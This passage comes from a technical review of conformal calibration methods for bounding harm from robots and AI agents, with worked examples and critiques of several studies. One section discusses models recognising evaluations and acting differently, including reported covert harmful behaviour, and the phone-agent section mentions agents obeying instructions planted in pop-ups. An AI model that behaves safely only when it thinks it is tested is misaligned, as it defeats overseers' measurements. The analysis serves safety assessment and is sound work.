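With every weight equal to 1, this is the ordinary rule. For a loss between 0 and B, the expected loss on the next mission is then at most

α + B · (w_1·d_1 + … + w_n·d_n)/(N + 1).

Here d_i is the total variation distance between the distribution of the mission sequence in its true order and its distribution after mission i and the next mission are swapped. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 if the missions are exchangeable, and 1 if someone could always tell the two orders apart. In the winter example every d_i is 5%, so with equal weights the bound is just under 6%, about what a robot would reach if it collided on every icy mission.

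To use the bound, the developer must know a limit on how much the next mission can differ from the old ones, and Farinhas and colleagues note that the true distances are typically unknown. This is harder for low targets, since keeping a 1% bound below 1.1% requires distances of at most 0.1%. Even if unfamiliar kinds of mission were the only possible change, showing with 95% confidence that they make up at most 0.1% of winter missions would take about 3,000 winter missions without one, and the engineer could recalibrate on those missions instead.

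Unequal weights help when recent missions resemble the next one more than old missions do. For steady drift, the paper suggests weights that shrink by a constant factor (0.99 in its experiments) with each step into the past. On an artificial labelling task with a risk target of 20%, the ordinary procedure had an average risk of 24.6% when the link between inputs and labels changed abruptly twice, and 22.5% when it drifted. The weighted version reduced these to 19.6% and 18.2%.

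These weights discard too much data when harm is rare. With a factor of 0.99, N + 1 never reaches 100 however many missions the engineer collects, so the correction B/(N + 1) always exceeds 1% for a collision indicator, and at a 1% target the robot would never leave its depot. A factor of 0.999 brings the correction for 999 missions down to 0.16%, but the oldest mission still counts 37% as much as a new one would, so the method adapts more slowly to drift.

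Detecting drift from collisions is slow. Suppose a monitor uses the same kind of e-value as in adaptive testing to bet that the risk has doubled from 1% to 2%. If it has, the monitor needs roughly 770 missions, with about 15 collisions, to reach a wealth of 20. If the target is one in 10,000, detecting a doubling takes about 78,000 missions. Drift can be detected faster from quantities recorded on every mission, such as wheel slip, the number of people nearby or the closest approach. Prinster and colleagues point to conformal martingales for detecting such shifts. These rank each new record among the earlier ones. The ranks should be evenly spread if the records are exchangeable, and the martingale bets that they are not. An alarm shows that the missions have changed, but not that they have become more dangerous.

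### A bolder robot meets different situations

Sometimes the developer causes the shift. A robot with a narrower margin enters alleys it used to avoid, and the old logs contain few missions there. Rerunning every mission at every margin in a simulator solves this problem if the simulator is good enough. Without one, the developer can use conformal policy control, Prinster and colleagues' method, which departs from a trusted policy by a calibrated amount. A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation.

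Suppose a parked van blocks the pavement. The trusted policy drives around it on the carriageway 1% of the time and otherwise waits, while a new, faster policy drives around it 40% of the time. The method caps each action's probability at β times its probability under the trusted policy, and rescales the results to add up to 1:

capped policy ∝ min(new policy, β × trusted policy).

With β = 2, the carriageway gets 2% and waiting stays at 60%, which become 3.2% and 96.8% after rescaling. A very small β gives the trusted policy, and a very large β gives the new policy.

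Calibration uses only the trusted policy's logs. Suppose these contain 999 blocked pavements, and the robot took the carriageway at 10 of them. At β = 2, the capped policy would take the carriageway 3.2 times as often as the trusted policy and wait 0.98 times as often, so the engineer weights the logged cases by those ratios to estimate its risk. The next case gets the largest possible weight and a loss of B. The procedure raises β from its most cautious value and stops before the weighted average exceeds α. At a 1% target, β can reach about 6.7 if the log has no collisions, and the robot then takes the carriageway 10% of the time. With one carriageway collision in the log, that rate would fall to 5%.

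The paper proves that the expected loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

where ε measures how much β changes, in relative terms, when one calibration case replaces another. With α = 1% and B = 1, an ε of 1% nearly doubles the bound. In the example, one collision more than halves β, so the guarantee is weak until the log is long enough that no single case matters much.

The trusted policy's actual risk must also be at most α, and the policy must have some chance of taking every action that the new policy might take. A planner that always waits behind vans produces no data about the carriageway, and many planners are deterministic in this way. The developer must be able to compute the probabilities under both policies. The exact weights require too much computation, so the paper approximates them, but the theorem covers only exact weights. The distribution of situations must also stay the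 same, which it won't if drivers change how they treat robots on the carriageway.

The method also works less well for long episodes. If an episode is a whole mission with 50 decisions, and the new policy is 1.1 times as likely as the trusted policy to make each decision in a logged mission, it is about 117 times as likely to make the whole sequence. A few logged missions would then dominate the average.

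In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for an artificial problem that imitates the design of biological molecules, and the researchers retrained it on the results after each round. The share of invalid sequences quickly rose above 80% without the cap, but the cap could hold it near a chosen target. Performance improved at targets above 60%. Targets that high are reasonable when a failure wastes a laboratory test, but they are far too high for a delivery robot.

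A reader can check the weights for this kind of shift. If the robot ran the new policy without a cap, the 10 carriageway cases would carry 40% of the total weight, so the safety claim would depend heavily on those ten cases. After deployment, the developer can check whether the robot meets each kind of situation as often as the calibration assumed.

### Retuning as data arrive

A robot in service keeps producing data, and its developer will want to retune the margin every week on all the data so far. As with repeated tests, each retuning is another chance to certify an unsafe margin. The probability of doing so at least once rises more slowly than it would with fresh data each time, because each week's data changes the growing dataset less.

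Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*, study procedures that pick the smallest λ whose average calibration loss is at most α − γ_n, where γ_n is a safety allowance that depends on n, the number of calibration cases. For the 0-or-1 loss of split conformal prediction, assuming the risk varies continuously around the target, they prove that if γ_n shrinks faster than √(log log n/n), the realised risk exceeds α at infinitely many values of n with probability 1. This applies to conformal risk control, whose allowance shrinks like 1/n, and to one-time high-probability bounds, whose allowances shrink like 1/√n.

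Their repair is a slightly larger allowance. When α is at most half of B, it is

γ_n = 1.44 · √(α(B − α)·h_n/n), with h_n = 2·ln(log₂(n/m) + 1) + ln(π²/(6δ)),

where m is the number of cases at which the procedure can first return something other than the fallback. With probability at least 1 − δ, the realised risk is then at most α at every n, so the developer can retune after each mission and stop at any time.

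The proof only has to track one setting, the one at which the true risk reaches α. As long as the average calibration loss at that setting never drops more than γ_n below α, the procedure never picks a less cautious setting. The slowly growing term h_n spreads the failure allowance δ over successive doublings of the data.

The table shows how many collisions each procedure tolerates at a 1% target, with δ = 5% where it applies.

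| Missions | Conformal risk control | Learn-then-test, used once | Anytime-valid version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 999 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| 9,999 | 99 | 83 | 63 |
| 99,999 | 999 | about 948 | 874 |

Retuning freely restricts the robot most early on. With m at 718, the robot spends its first 717 missions in the depot. In the invented data, even the widest margin had one collision in 999 missions, so the robot would still be there at the end. The difference shrinks as the data grow. A developer who does not need a margin before mission 9,999 can set m to 9,999 beforehand, which raises the number of collisions tolerated at that point from 63 to 73.

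The guarantee still requires independent missions from one distribution and a loss that never increases as the system becomes more cautious. Hultberg and colleagues extend it to shifts where the developer knows how much more or less likely each kind of case has become, but they leave open what happens when the developer's figures are wrong. Before adding a new mission to the calibration set, the developer has to rerun it in the simulator at the other margins. After a software update, the developer has to start a new record, because the old missions were run on a different system.

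This break doesn't show in the robot's behaviour, so a reader has to look for it in the documentation. The warning sign is a single 95% confidence figure attached to a margin that the developer has changed several times. The developer should state in the safety case how many calibrations it ran, including those whose results it never deployed, and how it decided when to stop.

### Controlling the average without a distribution

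Children may learn that the robot always stops for them and start jumping in front of it. When people adapt to a system, there may be no stable distribution to calibrate on and no sensible way to choose weights. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, do without a distribution and adjust the setting while the system runs. If a larger λ means more caution, their rule is

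λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(L_t − α),

where L_t is the loss in episode t and η is a step size. With a target of 1% and a step size of 0.1 m, each collision widens the robot's margin by 9.9 cm and each harmless mission narrows it by 1 mm.

For any sequence of events, even one chosen by an adversary, the average loss over the first T episodes is at most

α + ((λ_safe − λ_1)/η + K)/T.

The bound requires a safe setting, λ_safe, such that whenever the system spends K episodes in a row at λ_safe or above, its average loss over them is at most α. Adding up all the updates gives an average loss of α + (λ_{T+1} − λ_1)/(ηT). The bound holds because the setting can never climb more than Kη above λ_safe, since by then the losses are too low to push it further.

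Suppose the robot starts with a margin of 0.4 m and stays in its depot whenever the rule sets the margin at 1.2 m or more, so K = 1. The bound is then 1% + 9/T, which allows 19 collisions over 1,000 missions. The robot could hit someone on each of its first nine missions, stay in the depot for about the next 92 while the margin shrinks, and then start driving again, all without breaking the guarantee.

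The rule also gets more information from failures than from successes. As long as nothing goes wrong, the margin keeps narrowing, and it would reach zero after 400 harmless missions, so in effect the rule finds the limit of safe driving by crossing it. This is tolerable for failed grasps on a conveyor belt, one of the paper's examples, because they do little harm, happen often and are immediately visible. For deaths, the rule provides poor evidence. At a target of one death per million missions, the term 9/T alone exceeds the target until the robot has completed nine million missions, and nine deaths would be consistent with the bound.

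The paper's navigation experiment shows that a robot can meet a target for average distance and still collide with someone. A simulated robot crossed a busy area with recorded pedestrian movements, and the rule aimed to keep its average distance from the nearest person at 2 m or more. With the smallest step size, the average was 3.3 m, but the robot came within 0.61 m of someone and the paper records a collision. A planner that ignored people averaged 4.06 m and also collided. With step sizes at least twice the smallest, the robot avoided collisions and never came closer than about 1.1 m. The bound on the average holds for every step size, so the developer could not have used it to choose one.

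Repeated drift alarms soon after each recalibration are a sign that the distribution keeps changing. If a developer responds with a rule like the one above, the safety case should show the losses over time and the worst period, as well as the average.

### Models that can tell a test from real use

Some AI systems can recognise when they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. If a system behaves differently when it recognises a test, its calibration episodes are not exchangeable with its deployment episodes, even if the developer copies the deployment tasks exactly. The same task then produces different losses in testing and in deployment, and the calibration set contains only the losses from testing.

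Suppose a software agent does harm in 3% of real episodes but behaves perfectly in any test it recognises, and it recognises 90% of tests. Its measured risk is 0.3%, or about three harmful episodes in 999. With that result, both conformal risk control and learn-then-test would certify a 1% target. Running more tests would not correct the error, because the estimate would converge to 0.3% rather than 3%.

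Current language models are good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. The models' AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model scored highest.

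An AUROC of 0.76 implies a total variation distance of at least 0.31 between the two kinds of transcript, and 0.89 implies at least 0.53. If calibration and deployment differ this much, the bound of Farinhas and colleagues weakens a 1% target to a guarantee of 32% at best for the first distance and 54% at best for the second. The bound covers the worst case, and the actual loss may be lower because part of the difference is in topics and formats that may have nothing to do with harm. Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognise tests when asked, not whether they act on it. They regard their figures as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, provided the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

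Models also mention being evaluated without being prompted to. Li and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this rose from 20% to 80% over its training. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, gives a rate of 20.6% for an experimental model trained by reinforcement learning. Hobbhahn, of the evaluator Apollo Research, also reports that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour. This is the most damaging finding for calibration because it indicates that the measured loss depends on whether the model thinks it is being tested.

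Developers and evaluators have begun to qualify their results accordingly. OpenAI reported that a training method cut covert actions by its o3 model from 13% to 0.4% across its tests, but warned that the models' growing ability to recognise evaluations may have confounded the results. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of one leading model because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results would be unreliable.

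None of the statistical repairs works when a model recognises tests and behaves differently in service. Reweighting requires knowing how its behaviour differs, which the tests cannot show. A developer could count every recognised test as a full loss, which keeps the bound valid if the developer can identify all of them, but a model that recognised 20% of tests could then never be certified for an average loss below 20% of the maximum. Models also recognise tests without mentioning it, so reading their reasoning gives only a lower limit on how many they recognise.

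Calibrating on real episodes is a better remedy, if the developer can score them and the first episodes are safe enough to run. Replaying real conversations with the new model writing the last replies is a partial substitute. Li and colleagues found that such replays still carried traces of the model that wrote the original conversation, even after they regenerated up to nine messages. Researchers with access to a model's internals can also try to suppress its recognition of tests and see whether its behaviour changes.

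To detect the problem, a developer can ask the model to sort calibration episodes from real ones, search its reasoning for mentions of testing, and compare its losses on matched test and real episodes. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measured. A low score on one of these checks is therefore not a substitute for running the others. Comparing losses is most directly relevant to the guarantee, but when harm is rare it needs about as many real episodes as calibrating on them would.

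## What calibrated systems achieved in experiments

Researchers have tried these methods on warning systems for drivers and drones, damaged walking robots, software that turns written instructions into controllers, and AI agents that operate phones. The five studies compared here calibrate either an outcome of the whole system or a warning layer on top of it. All five use conformal methods, not learn-then-test, so their bounds hold on average over calibration sets. Most of the tests ran in simulators or on recorded data.

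### Warning a driver before a near miss

An early example calibrates the alarm and leaves the rest of the system alone. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, built a system that warns a driver when another road user is about to come too close. An existing model forecasts where everyone will be, and the forecast gives a predicted distance to the nearest road user, weighted so that someone straight ahead counts as closer than someone to the side. The forecast may be wrong, so the alarm needs calibrating:

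1. Collect recorded situations in which the true distance later fell below a chosen limit. Discard all the others.
2. Compute the predicted distance for each of these unsafe situations.
3. In a new situation, warn the driver unless its predicted distance is greater than nearly all of those in the unsafe set.

If the user enters a miss rate of 5% and there are 50 unsafe cases, the system stays silent only when the new prediction is higher than the predictions for at least 48 of them. By the same ranking argument as in split conformal prediction, it misses an unsafe situation with probability 3/51, or 5.9%. The proved upper limit on the miss rate for n unsafe cases is the entered rate plus 1/(n + 1), which is 7.0% here. A user who needs an actual miss rate of at most 5% has to enter a lower rate.

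Each episode is one unsafe situation, and the loss is 1 if it passes without a warning. Safe situations do not affect the calibration, so a developer can seek out dangerous ones, as long as they resemble those that drivers will meet. When Luo and colleagues deleted safe scenes from the calibration data, the results did not change meaningfully.

One test of the alarm used driving recorded in Boston and Singapore, with one trajectory from each 20-second scene. With 50 to 70 unsafe cases for calibration, the miss rate stayed within the proved limit and the false-alarm rate was well below 1%. A second test used a model that predicts whether a robot gripper will pick up an object. At a 5% miss rate, 11% of the good grasps set off the alarm, and at a 10% miss rate, 4% did.

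When the gripper's predictions were replaced with random numbers, the miss rate still stayed within its limit, but the false-alarm rate rose to between 90% and 95%. A guaranteed miss rate therefore does not show that an alarm can tell danger from safety, and a safety case has to report the false-alarm rate as well. Too little data also raises the false-alarm rate. The paper proves that no alarm based on ranking the predictions can guarantee a miss rate of ε from n unsafe cases with a false-alarm rate below 1 − (n + 1)ε. With ten unsafe cases and a 5% target, at least 45% of safe situations would set off the alarm.

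The bound covers less than a collision rate would. "Unsafe" means closer than a weighted distance, and about half of the scenes or more in the Boston and Singapore tests seem to have met that definition. No driver received the warnings, so the bound doesn't account for drivers who react late or learn to ignore them.

The guarantee also allows misses to cluster, which matters more to a company with a fleet than to one driver. Luo and colleagues argue that clustering was not a problem in their data because the variance of the miss rate over 100 random splits was below 0.003. But with the miss rate set to 4%, the variance of 0.0019 means a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points, roughly what independent misses would produce with about 50 unsafe cases for calibration and a similar number for testing. Since they took only one trajectory from each scene, the test could not have detected clustering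 within a drive.

### Learning what counts as unsafe from a person

Many failures are hard to define in advance. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) have a person watch a robot and stop it when its behaviour becomes unsafe. The method records the robot's state at each stop, such as a drone's position, tilt and velocity. In service, an alarm sounds when the robot comes near one of these states. The measure of nearness can also take into account the distance to states from safe runs.

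The calibration sets how close a state can come to a recorded unsafe state before the alarm sounds. For each recorded unsafe state, the method finds the distance to the closest of the others. With 25 unsafe runs and a target of 20%, the threshold is the 21st smallest of these 25 distances. Ordinary split conformal prediction would need separate unsafe runs to build the alarm and to calibrate it. Feldman and colleagues prove that this nearest-neighbour rule can use the same 25 runs for both, which is valuable when failures are scarce.

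The guarantee is that at most a share ε of unsafe runs pass without an alarm. If the robot's policy becomes unsafe in a share β of all runs, the chance of an unsafe run without an alarm is at most εβ. In a simulation, a drone flew to a goal among four obstacles that its planner had no information about, and 52% of its flights ended in a collision. The simulator could detect these collisions, so no person had to label them. With 25 unsafe flights and ε = 20%, the bound allows a collision without an alarm in up to 10.4% of flights. In 50 test flights with the alarm, there were no collisions.

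The bound held for every ε from 3.8% to 96% when the calibration was repeated 20 times, with 500 test flights each time. The lower end is 1/26, the lowest rate that 25 unsafe flights can support. At that rate, this drone could still collide without warning in 2% of flights. Alarm rules that used both safe and unsafe states gave fewer false alarms than rules that used only one kind. A rule that flagged anything far from past safe flights did badly because new starting points were often far from them. Even a perfect alarm would interrupt half the flights of a policy that crashes on every second flight.

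The proof counts an alarm as a success even if it sounds only in the unsafe state itself, so a warning at the moment a propeller touches a wall would satisfy the guarantee. Feldman and colleagues suggest that the person stop runs early, or that the engineer mark a state several steps before each failure. The bound also does not cover what happens after the alarm. They describe sending the drone back towards states where it has been safe before, and they report improved safety in 30 flights of a real drone across six navigation tasks. But sending the drone back changes the policy, so the proved miss rate does not automatically carry over.

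Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) calibrate a probability instead of an alarm. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, they predict the chance that a car steered by camera images will stay safe over the next frames, and adjust the prediction to match how often the car actually stays safe. An operator can act on this probability, but it doesn't limit how many failures happen without warning.

### Choosing routes for damaged robots

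The clearest evidence of what is lost by setting a strict target comes from *What Must a Model Tell a Planner*, the study of damaged robots. It simulates two walking robots made by Unitree, the four-legged Go2 and the humanoid H1, with weakened joints, extra loads or slippery feet. Each robot first makes two fairly safe trial crossings, which show how the damage affects it, and then gets a series of missions. For each one, the planner can choose a direct route with three hazardous stretches, a mixed route with one, or a detour with none, or it can decline the mission.

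Of the several planners the study compares, two show the contrast best. The terrain planner predicts the robot's chance of crossing each kind of ground and takes the fastest route whose overall chance is above 70% plus a margin. The policy planner has learned directly which route to prefer, and it takes that route only if its score exceeds the score for declining by a margin. In both cases, the margin is the setting to calibrate. A wider margin can make the terrain planner choose a route that the robot can't manage, so the study calibrates on each robot's monotone envelope.

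The table gives averages over 20 random choices of calibration robots, with 100 calibration robots each time.

| Robot and target | Terrain planner: infeasible routes chosen | Terrain planner: missions declined | Policy planner: infeasible routes chosen | Policy planner: missions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go2, no target | 6.5% | 5.3% | 9.5% | 4.4% |
| Go2, 10% | 5.9% | 6.9% | 8.2% | 8.7% |
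| Go2, 5% | 2.8% | 7.7% | 3.5% | 31.8% |
| Go2, 2% | 0.6% | 11.7% | 0.7% | 60.7% |
| H1, no target | 13.5% | 16.0% | 17.9% | 12.7% |
| H1, 10% | 9.4% | 22.3% | 10.3% | 32.4% |
| H1, 5% | 4.1% | 36.4% | 4.5% | 56.6% |
| H1, 2% | 1.0% | 59.9% | 1.2% | 81.8% |

The measured risk is at or below the target in every case except the policy planner on the H1 at the 10% target, where it is 0.3 percentage points too high, which could easily be chance. A single calibration set can give a higher risk than the average. At the 5% target on the H1, the worst of the 20 sets led to a risk of 5.8%.

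With the same guarantee at a 2% target, the Go2 accepted 88% of its missions with the terrain planner but only 39% with the policy planner. The terrain planner can search for another route when it rejects one, whereas the policy planner can only decline the mission. Training the policy with a penalty for infeasible routes closed much of the gap, but the best penalty changed with the target. The H1 did worse throughout, and at 2% even its terrain planner declined three in five missions.

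Part of that caution comes from the small calibration set. With 100 robots, the correction term is 1/101, which uses up about half of a 2% target. At any target below 0.99%, every planner would decline every mission. Near this limit, the result depends heavily on which robots are in the calibration set. A third kind of planner, which predicts the feasibility of whole routes, rejected every route in six of the 20 calibrations for the H1 at the 2% target.

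The risk is higher among accepted missions. For the policy planner on the H1 at 5%, infeasible choices made up 4.5% of all missions but about 10% of those it accepted.

The bound limits how often the planner chooses infeasible routes, not how often the robot physically fails, and the difference can be large. A route counts as feasible only if the robot succeeded in both of its trials on every part of it. Suppose a route has three crossings and the robot has a 90% chance of succeeding at each. It passes all six trials with probability 53%, and choosing the route then counts as zero loss, although the robot will fail to complete it 27% of the time.

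The guarantee also covers only robots and missions like those used for calibration. In tests on 80 Go2 robots with worse damage, the planners still chose infeasible routes on fewer than 5% of missions, but they declined between 45% and 61% of missions, partly because a check sends unfamiliar robots to the fallback. The result is encouraging for this one kind of shift, but no proof supports it.

### Building controllers from written requirements

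More calibration robots would have allowed stricter targets in the robot study, but more data would not have moved the limit that *NL2RCtrl* reached. *NL2RCtrl* tries to turn a written requirement for a simulated vehicle, such as never entering the purple region, into a controller that obeys it. A language model translates the requirement into linear temporal logic, a formal notation for what must happen over time. A solver then builds a controller that provably satisfies the formula, or reports that it cannot.

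The translation is the weak point, so the system samples ten formulas from the language model and groups those that mean the same thing. The controller must then satisfy the k most common meanings at once, where k is the setting that the study calibrates. Suppose one reading is that the vehicle must never enter the purple region, and another is that it must stay out until it has visited the green one. A controller that satisfies both never lets the vehicle into the purple region, so it is correct under either reading.

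The loss is 1 if the system issues a controller whose combined formula does not guarantee what the user meant, and 0 if it issues a correct one or none. If the solver fails at some value of k, the system issues no controller at that value or any larger one. Adding meanings can therefore turn a wrong controller into a correct one or into none, but never the reverse, so the loss cannot rise with k.

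The study used 4,736 written requirements that express 1,126 different formulas. It treated each formula, with all its wordings, as one case and averaged the loss over the wordings. It calibrated on 300 formulas and tested on the other 826.

| Target | Wrong controllers issued, share of all requirements | Controllers issued |
|---|---|---|
| None, one translation | 22.7% | 88.5% |
| 25% | 22.9% | 89.5% |
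| 20% | 16.4% | 86.3% |
| 15% | 13.5% | 84.6% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% |

Usefulness barely falls until the target reaches 10%, when the system stops issuing controllers. It stops because the formula was both satisfiable and strong enough to guarantee the user's meaning for only 82% of requirements, even with all ten translations combined. The language model sometimes makes the same mistake in all ten translations, and no value of k removes it. More data would barely help, since the correction term for 300 cases is already only 0.3%. To meet a target of 10% or lower, the developers would need a better translator or another way to detect doubtful requirements.

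As with the robots, the risk is higher among the cases where the system acts. At the 15% target, about 16% of the controllers it issued were wrong.

In the proof, a controller counts as wrong if it might disobey the instruction, even if the vehicle happens to do what the user wanted, so the bound is cautious in that respect. The bound relies on the solver being correct about the vehicle and on the reference formulas matching what users meant, though the benchmark's developers reviewed only some of these formulas by hand. The loss does not test obstacle avoidance, because the system adds it to every formula without using the language model.

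### Blocking harmful actions on a phone

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to AI agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. Such an agent can send money to the wrong person, grant an app access to private data, or follow instructions planted in a pop-up. Before each action runs, a model called the Guardian gives it a risk score based on the screen and the user's goal. If the score is below a threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, a second model, the Diagnostician, decides whether to stop, ask the user, or have the agent reconsider.

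Feng and colleagues used conformal risk control to set the threshold at which their system blocks a proposed action. Each action is one episode, with a loss of 1 if it is harmful and goes ahead. Lowering the threshold only blocks more actions, so it cannot increase the loss. The target risk was 5%. On 1,075 held-out actions, the chosen threshold let 967 through, of which 26 were harmful, a risk of 2.4% across all 1,075. The paper also describes these actions as the calibration pool, but they don't seem to be the ones that set the threshold, because in a variant of the system the procedure rejected a threshold that would have met the target on them. The size of the actual calibration set is therefore uncertain.

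That figure covers only the Guardian. Another experiment compared versions of the Diagnostician at the same threshold. In it, 1,003 of the 1,075 actions went ahead and 61 were harmful, a risk of 5.7%, which is above the target. The counts suggest that the Diagnostician released 36 actions that the Guardian had blocked, and that nearly all of them were harmful. A simpler, rule-based Diagnostician did worse, at 8.8%. Feng and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the system meets its target.

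The threshold was calibrated as if blocked actions could do no harm, but the Diagnostician then reviewed them and could let them go ahead. This is the same mistake as validating a detector and assuming that the robot is safe. The fix would be to calibrate the threshold on a loss that counts harm from every action that goes ahead, including those the Diagnostician lets through. That loss might no longer fall steadily as the threshold becomes more cautious, because blocking more actions sends more of them to a reviewer that makes mistakes.

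The target is also weaker than it sounds because each episode is a single action. If a task takes 20 actions, a risk of 5% per action allows an average of one harmful action per task. The labels use only what is visible at the current step, so they miss harm that builds up over several harmless-looking steps. The risk is measured over all proposed actions, so the harmful share of executed actions can exceed the target, although the paper suggests that a 1% target would ensure that this share is at most 1%.

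To test CORA on tasks unlike the calibration data, the researchers wrote 150 harmful phone tasks and 150 harmless ones. On the harmful set, 4.4% of all steps were harmful and executed with CORA, compared with 3.6% for the same kind of agent without it. The agent without CORA also executed far fewer steps, 44% against 80%. The paper calls this share the "goal achievement rate", but defines it by execution, not success. For some of the other agents, the reported harm rate per executed step is lower than the rate per step overall, which is impossible under the paper's definitions, so I would not rely on the comparison between systems.

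Including the harmless tasks in the average cuts CORA's rate from 4.4% to 2.2% without making the agent safer, because half of the steps then come from tasks in which nothing can go wrong. Any target averaged over all proposed actions depends on how often the agent encounters dangerous situations, so a threshold calibrated on one mixture of tasks gives no bound for a user whose tasks are riskier.

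CORA seems to reduce the agent's usefulness only slightly. It referred 0.4% of steps in the harmless tasks to the Diagnostician, compared with 19% in the harmful ones. On 20 ordinary phone tasks from another benchmark, the agent completed eight with CORA and six without it, but the sample is too small to show a real difference.

### The levels reached and the levels that hazards require

The next table compares the targets in these studies with the lowest targets their data could have supported, assuming a calibration set with no failures. The last column is for a rule fixed beforehand on other data and tested with the exact binomial test.

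| Study | One case | Calibration cases | Target | Lowest target, on average over calibration sets | Lowest target, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, driving | An unsafe scene | 50 to 70 | 5% | 1.4% to 2.0% | 4.2% to 5.8% |
| Feldman and colleagues | An unsafe flight | 25 | 20% | 3.8% | 11.3% |
| *What Must a Model Tell a Planner* | A robot | 100 | 2% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
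| *NL2RCtrl* | A formula | 300 | 15% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| Feng and colleagues | A proposed action | 1,075, if all served for calibration | 5% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

One hundred robots would have been too few to certify the strictest target, 2%, with 95% confidence, even if none had chosen a bad route. The last row is optimistic because actions from the same task resemble each other, so 1,075 of them carry less information than 1,075 independent cases.

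Real hazards require far lower rates. At the American rate of about one death per 100 million miles, a ten-mile trip has a one in ten million chance of a death. A 2% target is 200,000 times higher. The two rates should differ, because choosing a poor route is much less serious than killing someone. But if a phone agent that can move money proposes 100 actions a day, a 5% risk allows five harmful actions daily.

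The warning systems are closer to the failure rates that hazards require than their targets suggest, because their miss rates apply only to situations that are already dangerous. An alarm that misses 5% of these situations cuts unwarned failures by a factor of 20. With that alarm, reaching one failure in ten million trips requires that the system fail on no more than one trip in 500,000 without the alarm, and that the people or software responding to it never fail. The drone that crashed on half of its flights would still crash without warning on about 2% of them, even with the lowest miss rate that 25 crashes can support.

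More simulation could allow lower targets in the robot study. A target of one in 10,000 would take 9,999 calibration robots, or about three million short runs at the study's roughly 300 per robot. The labels would then become the obstacle, because two trials per crossing are too few to distinguish a robot that falls once in ten attempts from one that falls once in 10,000. Showing with 95% confidence that one robot falls at most once in 10,000 attempts at one crossing would take about 30,000 runs without a fall.

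## Judging a system-level bound against module guarantees in a safety case

An engineer can bound how often a robot collides with something by calibrating outcomes, or by calibrating the detector so strictly that any careful planner using it has a bound on collisions. The two methods require a regulator to accept different assumptions, and they differ in what still holds after a software update.

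### A detector calibrated for any planner

*Perceive With Confidence* is a detailed example of the module route. A four-legged robot crosses rooms that it has not seen before, and a pre-trained detector draws boxes around the chairs in its way. The detector's errors depend on where the robot stands. If an engineer calibrates on the views from one set of paths, the calibrated detector makes the planner choose other paths with other views, and the guarantee lapses. The method avoids this circle by holding the detector to its worst view in each room:

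1. Simulate 400 rooms, each 8 m square with one to five chairs, and fix 2,000 positions from which the robot might look.
2. For each room, find the smallest distance by which every side of every box must move outwards so that, from all 2,000 positions, the boxes contain the chairs in view. This distance is the room's score.
3. Choose an inflation large enough that, for 99% of calibration sets, at most 15% of new rooms need more. With 400 rooms, the inflation may fall short in about 43 of them. Ordinary split conformal prediction would allow 59, but its guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets.
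4. Let the planner use only the space outside the inflated boxes, and forbid any move after which a collision would be unavoidable.

In at least 85% of new rooms, the boxes fully contain every visible chair in every view, so a planner that obeys step 4 cannot hit a chair. The collision risk is at most 15% for any such planner. Strictly, the guarantee covers only views from the 2,000 sampled positions, and it holds only if the chairs do not move.

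The inflation was 0.75 m, so the robot at first treats a chair half a metre wide as an obstacle 2 m wide. As it moves, it treats ground as occupied only if every view so far has marked it as occupied, so the obstacles soon shrink. This is safe only because the calibration covers all views at once, since a single view that missed a chair would delete it from the robot's map.

The robot had no collisions in 100 new simulated rooms. It was also safe in 27 of 30 real rooms with unfamiliar chairs, while a robot whose detector was calibrated on the average view collided in half. A robot with a true collision risk of exactly 15% would be safe in at least 27 of 30 rooms about a third of the time, so the real trials are consistent with the bound but do not confirm it.

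### Adding up errors inside one detector

A detector can miss an object, draw its box too small or give it the wrong label. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) tunes one setting for each error: the confidence below which the detector drops a box, the margin around each remaining box, and a threshold that decides how many labels it lists per object. The ordinary proof of conformal risk control does not apply, because the first setting determines which boxes remain and so affects the other two errors, and the engineer tunes all three settings on the same images.

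The solution is to compute the confidence setting twice, once counting the next image as a full loss, as usual, and once counting it as no loss. The setting the engineer would pick if they knew the next image's true loss lies between the two. The engineer tunes the margins and labels with the less cautious setting but deploys the detector with the more cautious one. If losses never rise as the setting becomes more cautious, the errors in service are no worse than those the engineer tuned for.

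Andéol and colleagues calibrated on 2,500 everyday photographs, with limits of 2% for the confidence step and 5% each for boxes and labels. The guaranteed bound on the larger of the box and label losses is 10%, the sum of their limits. On another 2,500 photographs, the measured value was between 8.3% and 10.0%, depending on the choice of losses. The detector reported about 19 boxes per image when the confidence loss was the fraction of boxes missing, and 26 when any shortfall counted as a full loss. None of the steps penalises a box drawn where there is no object, although a planner would brake for it.

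Adding up module limits is always valid, but it takes more calibration data as the chain of modules grows. If a detector, a motion predictor and a planner share a 1% target equally, each gets a third of 1% and needs at least 299 calibration cases, whereas calibrating the outcome directly needs 99.

### What a module's calibration is worth to the system

How good does a module have to be for the system to meet its target? Deglurkar and colleagues derive the answer by splitting the probability of a bad outcome:

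P(bad outcome) = Σ P(bad outcome | l, z) · P(l | z) · P(z).

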